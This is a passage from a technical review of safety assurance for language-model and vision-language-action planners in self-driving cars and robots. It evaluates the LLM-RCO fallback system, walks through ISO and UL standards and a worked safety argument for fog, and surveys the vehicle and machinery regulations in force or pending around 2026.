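The discussion so far has treated the language model as the component that needs protection. In *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead use it as the backup. Their system, LLM-RCO, takes over from an ordinary driving network when part of the camera view is missing. They argue that stopping at once disrupts traffic, and that people can drive with a partly blocked view by using common sense about what may be behind the obstruction.

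LLM-RCO has four modules:

- **Hazard inference.** A multimodal language model studies recent camera frames and guesses what is in the missing area and how it is moving.
- **Short-term motion planner.** A language model either plans a few cautious steps or makes the car stop, observe and then move. It attaches a condition to each step.
- **Action condition verifier.** Before each step, a set of rules checks whether the missing areas have changed. It also assumes an immediate hazard if missing areas and detected road users fill more than 5% of the image.
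- **Safety constraint generator.** A language model sets limits on speed, acceleration, braking and following distance to suit the weather and traffic.

Hu and colleagues built a dataset of 53,895 simulated driving clips to train a small model for the first of these tasks. Each clip has five frames, with a traffic light, sign, pedestrian or bicycle blacked out. The labels give the hidden object, its motion and whether the car should move or stop. General-purpose models often failed to infer hidden pedestrians and bicycles, and tended to stop the car when it could have moved.

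The team then tested LLM-RCO in CARLA on 36 routes, with InterFuser and TransFuser, two driving networks that use cameras and lidar. Software detected and blacked out one kind of object in the images, and LLM-RCO took control whenever this happened. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. With nothing hidden, InterFuser scored 71.3 out of 100 and TransFuser 13.2. The table gives the scores with GPT-4o-mini as the language model.

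| Hidden object | InterFuser alone | With LLM-RCO | TransFuser alone | With LLM-RCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 27.4 | 30.7 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Stop signs | 21.2 | 21.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Pedestrians | 15.1 | 20.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Bicycles | 36.5 | 41.8 | 6.5 | 9.1 |

Most of the scores rose, but the gains are small compared with the losses. Hiding pedestrians lowered InterFuser's score by 56 points, and LLM-RCO recovered five of them. With only three runs, and a spread of about five or six points between them, those five could be due to chance.

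These scores also exclude the language model's response time. When Hu and colleagues included it and limited each run to 30 minutes, InterFuser with LLM-RCO completed only about 41% of its routes' length on average when pedestrians were hidden. It completed no more without LLM-RCO, so something else in the set-up was also slow, possibly the software that hides the objects. LLM-RCO still raised the score slightly, from 16.1 to 18.8.

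The experiment made the task easier than real fog would. The prompt describes the black areas as invisible and outlines them in red, whereas fog has no outline. The black areas also appear only where the software has found an object of the chosen kind, so each one reveals that something important is there. A simple rule to slow down near any black area might have done as well. Hu and colleagues compare LLM-RCO only with driving networks that keep using the damaged images, not with a conventional fallback that slows down or stops.

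A test of the separate modules, with bicycles hidden and the 30-minute limit, suggests that much of the improvement came from the rule-based verifier. Adding the two language-model modules, hazard inference and the motion planner, raised TransFuser's score from 5.0 to 15.3, and adding the verifier raised it to 26.5. InterFuser's score fell slightly with the language-model modules, from 31.3 to 30.9, then rose to 33.3 with the verifier.

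The constraint generator could make an emergency worse. In an example for rain at sunset, the language model sets a maximum speed of 40 km/h and, to keep the drive gentle, a maximum deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. If the car brakes harder than that, the software eases the brakes. At that limit, the car needs about 21 metres to stop from 40 km/h, not counting reaction time, compared with about 10 metres at 6 metres per second squared. The limit would therefore cause the car to hit a pedestrian 15 metres ahead.

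A language model may be useful when the view is poor, because a conventional planner has no rule for many of the things that could be behind a parked van or a patch of mud. It is probably safest to let the model's predictions make the car more cautious but never less. A prediction that a child may be hidden would then lower the car's speed limit, but a prediction that the road is clear would not raise it. DualAD already restricts its language model this way by taking the lower of two speeds.

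## Would the evidence satisfy the safety standards and the law?

The evidence described so far would fit into a safety case, but it would not yet support a strong claim about fog. Neither the main standards nor the new United Nations rules set a maximum crash rate for automated driving in fog. A carmaker has to propose an acceptable level of risk itself and argue that its car stays within it.

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the American body UL are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Type-approval regulations, which govern official permission to sell a model of vehicle, are binding. In practice the two are connected. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, point out that manufacturers need a safety argument for type approval, and that it also reduces their legal risk after a crash.

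### When a part fails, and when nothing does

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S, from 0 to 3), exposure (E, from 1 to 4) and controllability (C, from 0 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). For ratings of 1 or more, the standard's table amounts to a sum:

$$S + E + C = 7,\ 8,\ 9,\ 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{level A, B, C, D}$$

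Level D brings the strictest requirements. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Controllability means the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. Shinde and colleagues note that it therefore can't apply directly to a car without a driver.

In fog, a car can drive into a truck even though its camera works as designed and its computer runs the model correctly. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from the limits of a system that works as designed, as well as foreseeable misuse. A frozen camera falls under ISO 26262, so both standards apply to a car that loses a camera in fog.

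Whether a hazard is analysed further can depend on which standard is applied. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give an example from the chipmaker Qualcomm. A car that lets its driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways mistakes a similar road nearby for a motorway. They rate the hazard 2 each for severity, exposure and controllability, a total of 6, so ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management. ISO 21448 requires a further risk assessment because the severity and controllability ratings are both above zero.

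ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas. These examples apply it to a language-model planner.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Light fog on a straight road, which the car has handled in many tests | Dense fog in which tests showed that the planner misses a stationary car |
| Unknown | An untested mixture of fog and roadworks that the car would handle | Fog, a scratched lens and an unusual trailer, which together would cause a crash |

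Engineers shrink the known unsafe area by improving the system or by excluding the unsafe conditions from its operational design domain (ODD). They shrink the unknown unsafe area by searching for new failures. This search is especially hard with a language-model planner, and engineers have to repeat it after each update.

The developer must also set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. Two common principles are that the system should be at least as good as the one it replaces and that its benefits should outweigh any new risks. Abbaspour and colleagues use a target of one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target in fog would take about three million kilometres of driving in fog without such an event. If fog makes up 0.5% of driving, a fleet would have to cover 600 million kilometres in total, nearly twice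 the distance Waymo had reported by August 2026.

### Standards for AI, weather limits and the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends those two standards to AI components. Under it, developers must write safety requirements for the AI, link each one to requirements for the training and test data, check the results, and monitor the system in use. A modified AI system must be approved again before it returns to operation. For a planner built on a general-purpose model, linking the safety requirements to the data is the hardest step, because the carmaker can't inspect the model's original training data.

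Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of such requirements for software that checks whether a car is inside its ODD. The software's accuracy must drop by less than 1% in light to moderate rain or fog. It must calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If this falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin a controlled slowdown within 100 milliseconds.

These draft requirements are useful because an engineer can test them, but the numbers need care. Another requirement combines 99% accuracy with no more than one wrong classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, a system makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 mistakes. The ten-hour limit is so much stricter that the percentage adds almost nothing. The confidence threshold is also only as reliable as the model's calibration, which was poor for several of the vision-language models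 tested in glare.

ISO 34503 gives engineers a common way to describe an ODD, including road types, weather and other traffic. A carmaker can use it to state that its system works on motorways with at least 100 metres of visibility. This does not show whether the car can recognise when visibility falls below that limit. Visibility also normally describes how far a person can see, not how far the car can detect an obstacle.

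UL 4600, for autonomous products, is about the safety case as a whole. It doesn't prescribe a technology or a test. It also includes safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show during operation whether a claim in the safety case still holds. A newer document, ISO/TS 5083, brings several of these standards together for cars at Levels 3 and 4. (At Level 3 the car drives itself but can ask a human to take over.)

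Even full compliance may not prove the main claim. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, argue in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that a developer of end-to-end AI driving can't rely on standards alone, because validated standards and guidance for it are lacking.

### Safety-case patterns for a driving VLA

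Researchers have begun to write safety-case templates for VLAs. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds its templates around SimLingo, the research VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator. It mainly covers passengers' instructions, such as telling the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it.

Their method adds "safe events", the expected results of following a safe instruction, to a conventional hazard analysis. They list five functions that SimLingo must perform: process camera information properly, reach the destination, comment on the driving, align its actions with language, and reject dangerous instructions. They then examine nine situations, such as overtaking, changing lanes and reversing.

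The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and other road users who behave randomly. Two reusable argument patterns support this claim, one for the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and the other for the claim that it accepts suitable ones. Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation, and the analyst then looks for evidence in the system's documents and outputs.

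This gives a developer a place to put evidence but doesn't supply the evidence. Yu and colleagues don't discuss failure rates for the individual claims. They include the second pattern partly because SimLingo has to accept safe instructions to reach its destination in the CARLA simulator without collecting too many penalty points. Those penalties are only a rough substitute for harm on a road.

Sensing appears in the argument in two places, the statement that SimLingo uses a camera and the claim that it processes camera information properly. None of the nine situations specifies the weather or visibility, yet fog can make a safe instruction dangerous. "Overtake" may be reasonable on an empty road with a clear view of 500 metres but reckless with a view of 50. A developer could extend the patterns by subdividing each situation by observation condition, but nine situations and 20 conditions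 would make 180 branches, each needing its own evidence.

Yu and colleagues leave inconsistent sensor data, uncertainty, and ambiguous or hostile instructions to future work, and the five functions also omit response time. Feakins and colleagues cover response time in their partial safety case, so the two arguments would complement each other. Neither argument has a developed branch for fog.

### An argument for fog down to 100 metres

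Loba and colleagues, from the Technical University of Braunschweig and several vehicle companies, provide a better model for such a branch. Their example is an automated truck that is not allowed to operate in heavy snowfall. They argue that leaving the ODD does not create unreasonable risk because the truck measures the snowfall correctly, recognises that it has left the ODD, and carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. They added the last claim to the template they started with because a truck can recognise heavy snow and still fail to respond.

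A similar argument could support the claim that a planner is acceptably safe in fog with visibility down to 100 metres, where "acceptably safe" means fewer than one serious collision per million kilometres in fog. Suppose a VLA proposes trajectories on a motorway and a simple checker with its own radar can override it. The last column of the table lists defeaters, Chen and colleagues' term for counterarguments that engineers must either refute or openly accept as remaining risk.

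| Claim | Evidence it needs | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car recognises when visibility falls below 100 m | Comparison of its estimates with roadside instruments in real fog | Patchy fog, a dirty lens or worn lane markings |
| 2. At 100 m visibility, the checker detects obstacles within a known distance | Detection distances in real fog for cars, people and debris | Radar treats a stationary car as background |
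| 3. The car can always stop within that distance | Proof of the speed rule, brake tests and measured response times | A slippery road or an overloaded computer |
| 4. The VLA rarely proposes a dangerous plan in such fog | Closed-loop trials of the exact version in the car | Synthetic fog that differs from real fog |
| 5. The checker stops nearly all the dangerous plans that remain | Trials of the VLA and checker together on the same foggy scenes | An obstacle that both of them miss |
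| 6. Below 100 m, the car reaches a safe state | Trials of slowing down and pulling over in denser fog | No view of the hard shoulder |

Claim 3 is the strongest, because a conventional proof covers much of it. Claim 4 has very little evidence today, but the checker reduces how much depends on it. If the VLA proposes a dangerous plan once per 1,000 kilometres in fog, the checker must catch at least 999 of every 1,000 such plans to meet the target. Engineers have to measure the checker's catch rate with the VLA running too, because fog can make both fail at the same time.

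For claim 6, Shinde and colleagues offer a way to compare the fallback on paper with the one the car can achieve. They grade fallbacks from T0, the most capable, to T3, where no fallback is available, and calculate

$$\Delta T = T_{\text{achievable}} - T_{\text{designed}}$$

for each kind of fault and each set of conditions. Suppose the maker designed the car to pull over reliably, which is T1, but in dense fog it can only stop in its lane, which is T2. The gap is then 1. The maker has to qualify the claim, test further or restrict the ODD. If the gap is 2 or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless the design or ODD changes.

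Claim 1 is probably the weakest. The detection distances, the speed limit and the decision to leave the motorway all depend on it, and the checker can't compensate if it uses the same wrong estimate of visibility. Loba and colleagues identify the same weakness in their snow example, in which a truck that fails to recognise heavy snow never starts its minimal-risk manoeuvre. The Tesla investigation suggests that such failures are realistic.

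A rough calculation shows how much margin the claim needs. Suppose the car's visibility estimate has a standard deviation of 20% of the true value. In fog with 80 metres of visibility, the car would estimate more than 100 metres about 11% of the time and keep driving. To keep such mistakes below 1% when true visibility is at the 100-metre limit, the car would have to treat any estimate under about 147 metres as outside its ODD. But at a true visibility of 130 metres, which should be acceptable, about three quarters of its estimates would fall below that threshold. The maker would have to build a better visibility sensor or accept a car that often treats light fog as outside its ODD.

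Loba and colleagues propose tracking the share of heavy snowfall that the truck fails to recognise. The same measure for fog would be a sensible indicator, but a car can't count the cases it fails to recognise, so somebody has to compare its records with weather station data or review the recordings.

### Robots

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 revision, the first since 2011, has one part for robots and another for the workplaces in which companies install them. The revision describes the required safety functions in more detail and brings in guidance on robots that share space with people. One safety function slows or stops the robot before somebody gets too close. The minimum distance is

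$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

where $S_h$ is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ how far the robot moves while it reacts, and $S_s$ how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for an arm reaching past the sensor's detection boundary. $Z_d$ is the error in the person's measured position and $Z_r$ the error in the robot's own position.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot moving at 1 metre a second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.3. The first three terms add up to 0.89 metres. Adding 0.2 metres for reach and 0.1 for sensor error ($Z_d$), and ignoring the robot's own position error, gives a minimum distance of about 1.2 metres. $Z_d$ is the same kind of margin as the $\varepsilon$ in the safe following distance for cars.

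This approach suits a language-model planner because the planner can remain outside the safety function. A VLA may choose any movement, as long as a separate, certified sensor stops the arm in time. A smear on the VLA's camera then doesn't affect the distance the arm keeps from people. It can still make the robot drop a heavy part or pour hot coffee in the wrong place, so the application needs its own risk assessment. ISO 10218 is for industrial robots, and a separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

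A robot that must balance can fall if its motors stop, so it needs a different fallback. An ISO group has been drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, including legged and some wheeled ones. The standard appears to be unfinished, so makers of humanoid robots have no dedicated ISO safety standard to follow and must justify their own fallback.

The European Union's binding rules for robots will change on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces the Machinery Directive. The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Whether this category includes a model whose parameters stay fixed after training is debatable. A VLA that only chooses movements, with a conventional safety function around it, may also fall outside the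 category. Manufacturers who follow a voluntary standard that the EU has formally recognised under the regulation are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The largest change in vehicle law came on 24 June 2026, when the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the same requirements for automated driving under two agreements. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the 1958 agreement provides mutual recognition, so a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, to which the United States, Canada and China belong, does not provide mutual recognition.

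UN Regulation 185, which contains the rules for the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object.

A manufacturer will have to submit a safety case, run an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles in service. According to UN News (2026), its test environments, including simulators, must also meet strict credibility criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, reports that the manufacturer must describe the ODD, including weather and lighting. The draft required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it set no numerical performance limits and mandated no particular technology. It therefore does not forbid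 a VLA, and the manufacturer can set a visibility limit of 100 metres if it can defend that choice.

These rules cover automated driving, not driver assistance, so they would not apply to the VLAs that XPENG and Li Auto sell as Level 2 products. A separate UN rule, Regulation 171, covers driver assistance. CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* describes Mercedes-Benz's plans to use that regulation's harmonised framework in other markets. The cars in which a VLA already chooses the trajectory therefore do not need the safety case that the new rules require of a driverless car.

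The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, sets binding EU rules for the type approval of fully automated vehicles. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* reports that three European Parliament committees have backed the idea that countries should recognise one another's permits for testing and deploying automated vehicles, and that Parliament is expected to vote on its negotiating position in December.

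The EU AI Act largely leaves vehicles to those type-approval rules. Its requirements for high-risk AI don't apply to vehicles directly, but the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied more directly to machinery, treating AI as high-risk if it was a safety component and the machine needed an independent assessment. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, so robot makers do not have to meet them yet. Machinery makers had also pressed for the same treatment as vehicles, and anyone preparing a robot for sale will need the amended text.

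In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal regulation specifically covers the safety of automated driving. The UN rules don't automatically change this. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) states that each country in the 1998 agreement goes through its own process and may decide not to adopt them. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy them into its regulations, though they may still influence regulators and companies. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the current mix of state rules, but it does not appear to have become law.

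NHTSA's recent proposals mostly remove obstacles to new designs. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes one from October that would drop some requirements for manual light controls in automated vehicles and standardise optional cyan marker lamps. Such changes don't address whether a planner works in fog. NHTSA can still investigate defects once a vehicle is on the road, as it has with Tesla.

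The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is demanding in fog, because a careful driver slows down or stays at home. The regulator assesses a vehicle for the places and circumstances in which it is meant to drive itself, so a visibility limit would be part of the assessment. The Act is law, but the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

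China has a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, for Levels 3 and 4. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, it applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the human in a Level 3 car doesn't take over when required, the car must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

### Can process and monitoring replace a guarantee?

The UN rules rely more on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained this in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

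One good reason for this is that the range of driving conditions is too large for anyone to test completely, as Chen and colleagues note. Another is that a developer might train its model until it passed a fixed fog test without improving in other fog. Loba and colleagues regard evidence from the field as a way to make up for what engineers could not know beforehand. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the rules, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety".

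Critics can object that an argument without a numerical limit leaves too much to the judgement of the company that writes it and the authority that reviews it. *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, from the German trade magazine Autohaus, calls the driving skill that the rules demand modest. Detailed guidance on suitable evidence was still a draft in mid-2026, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) suggests a change under which degraded performance would count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of how often it occurs and how serious it is. That is logical, but nobody knows how often a language-model planner's performance degrades in fog.

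Monitoring can eventually measure the planner's crash rate in fog. If 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and fog makes up 0.5% of that time, together they spend 50 hours a day in fog. If the planner causes a crash once in every 1,000 hours of fog, the company will see one about every 20 days and can act. If the true rate is very low, confirming that it is below one in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours in fog without a crash, or more than 16 years with this fleet. A fleet ten times as large would need about 20 months, and any update to the model in that time would weaken the evidence.

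Monitoring therefore takes longer to confirm a good planner than to expose a bad one, and people on the road bear the risk in the meantime. A company can reduce that risk by starting with low speeds and a minimum visibility of, say, 300 metres, and relaxing these limits only as evidence accumulates. The UN rules allow this because the manufacturer declares the ODD. Monitoring can't justify starting at 100 metres if nobody has measured how far the car can see in those conditions.
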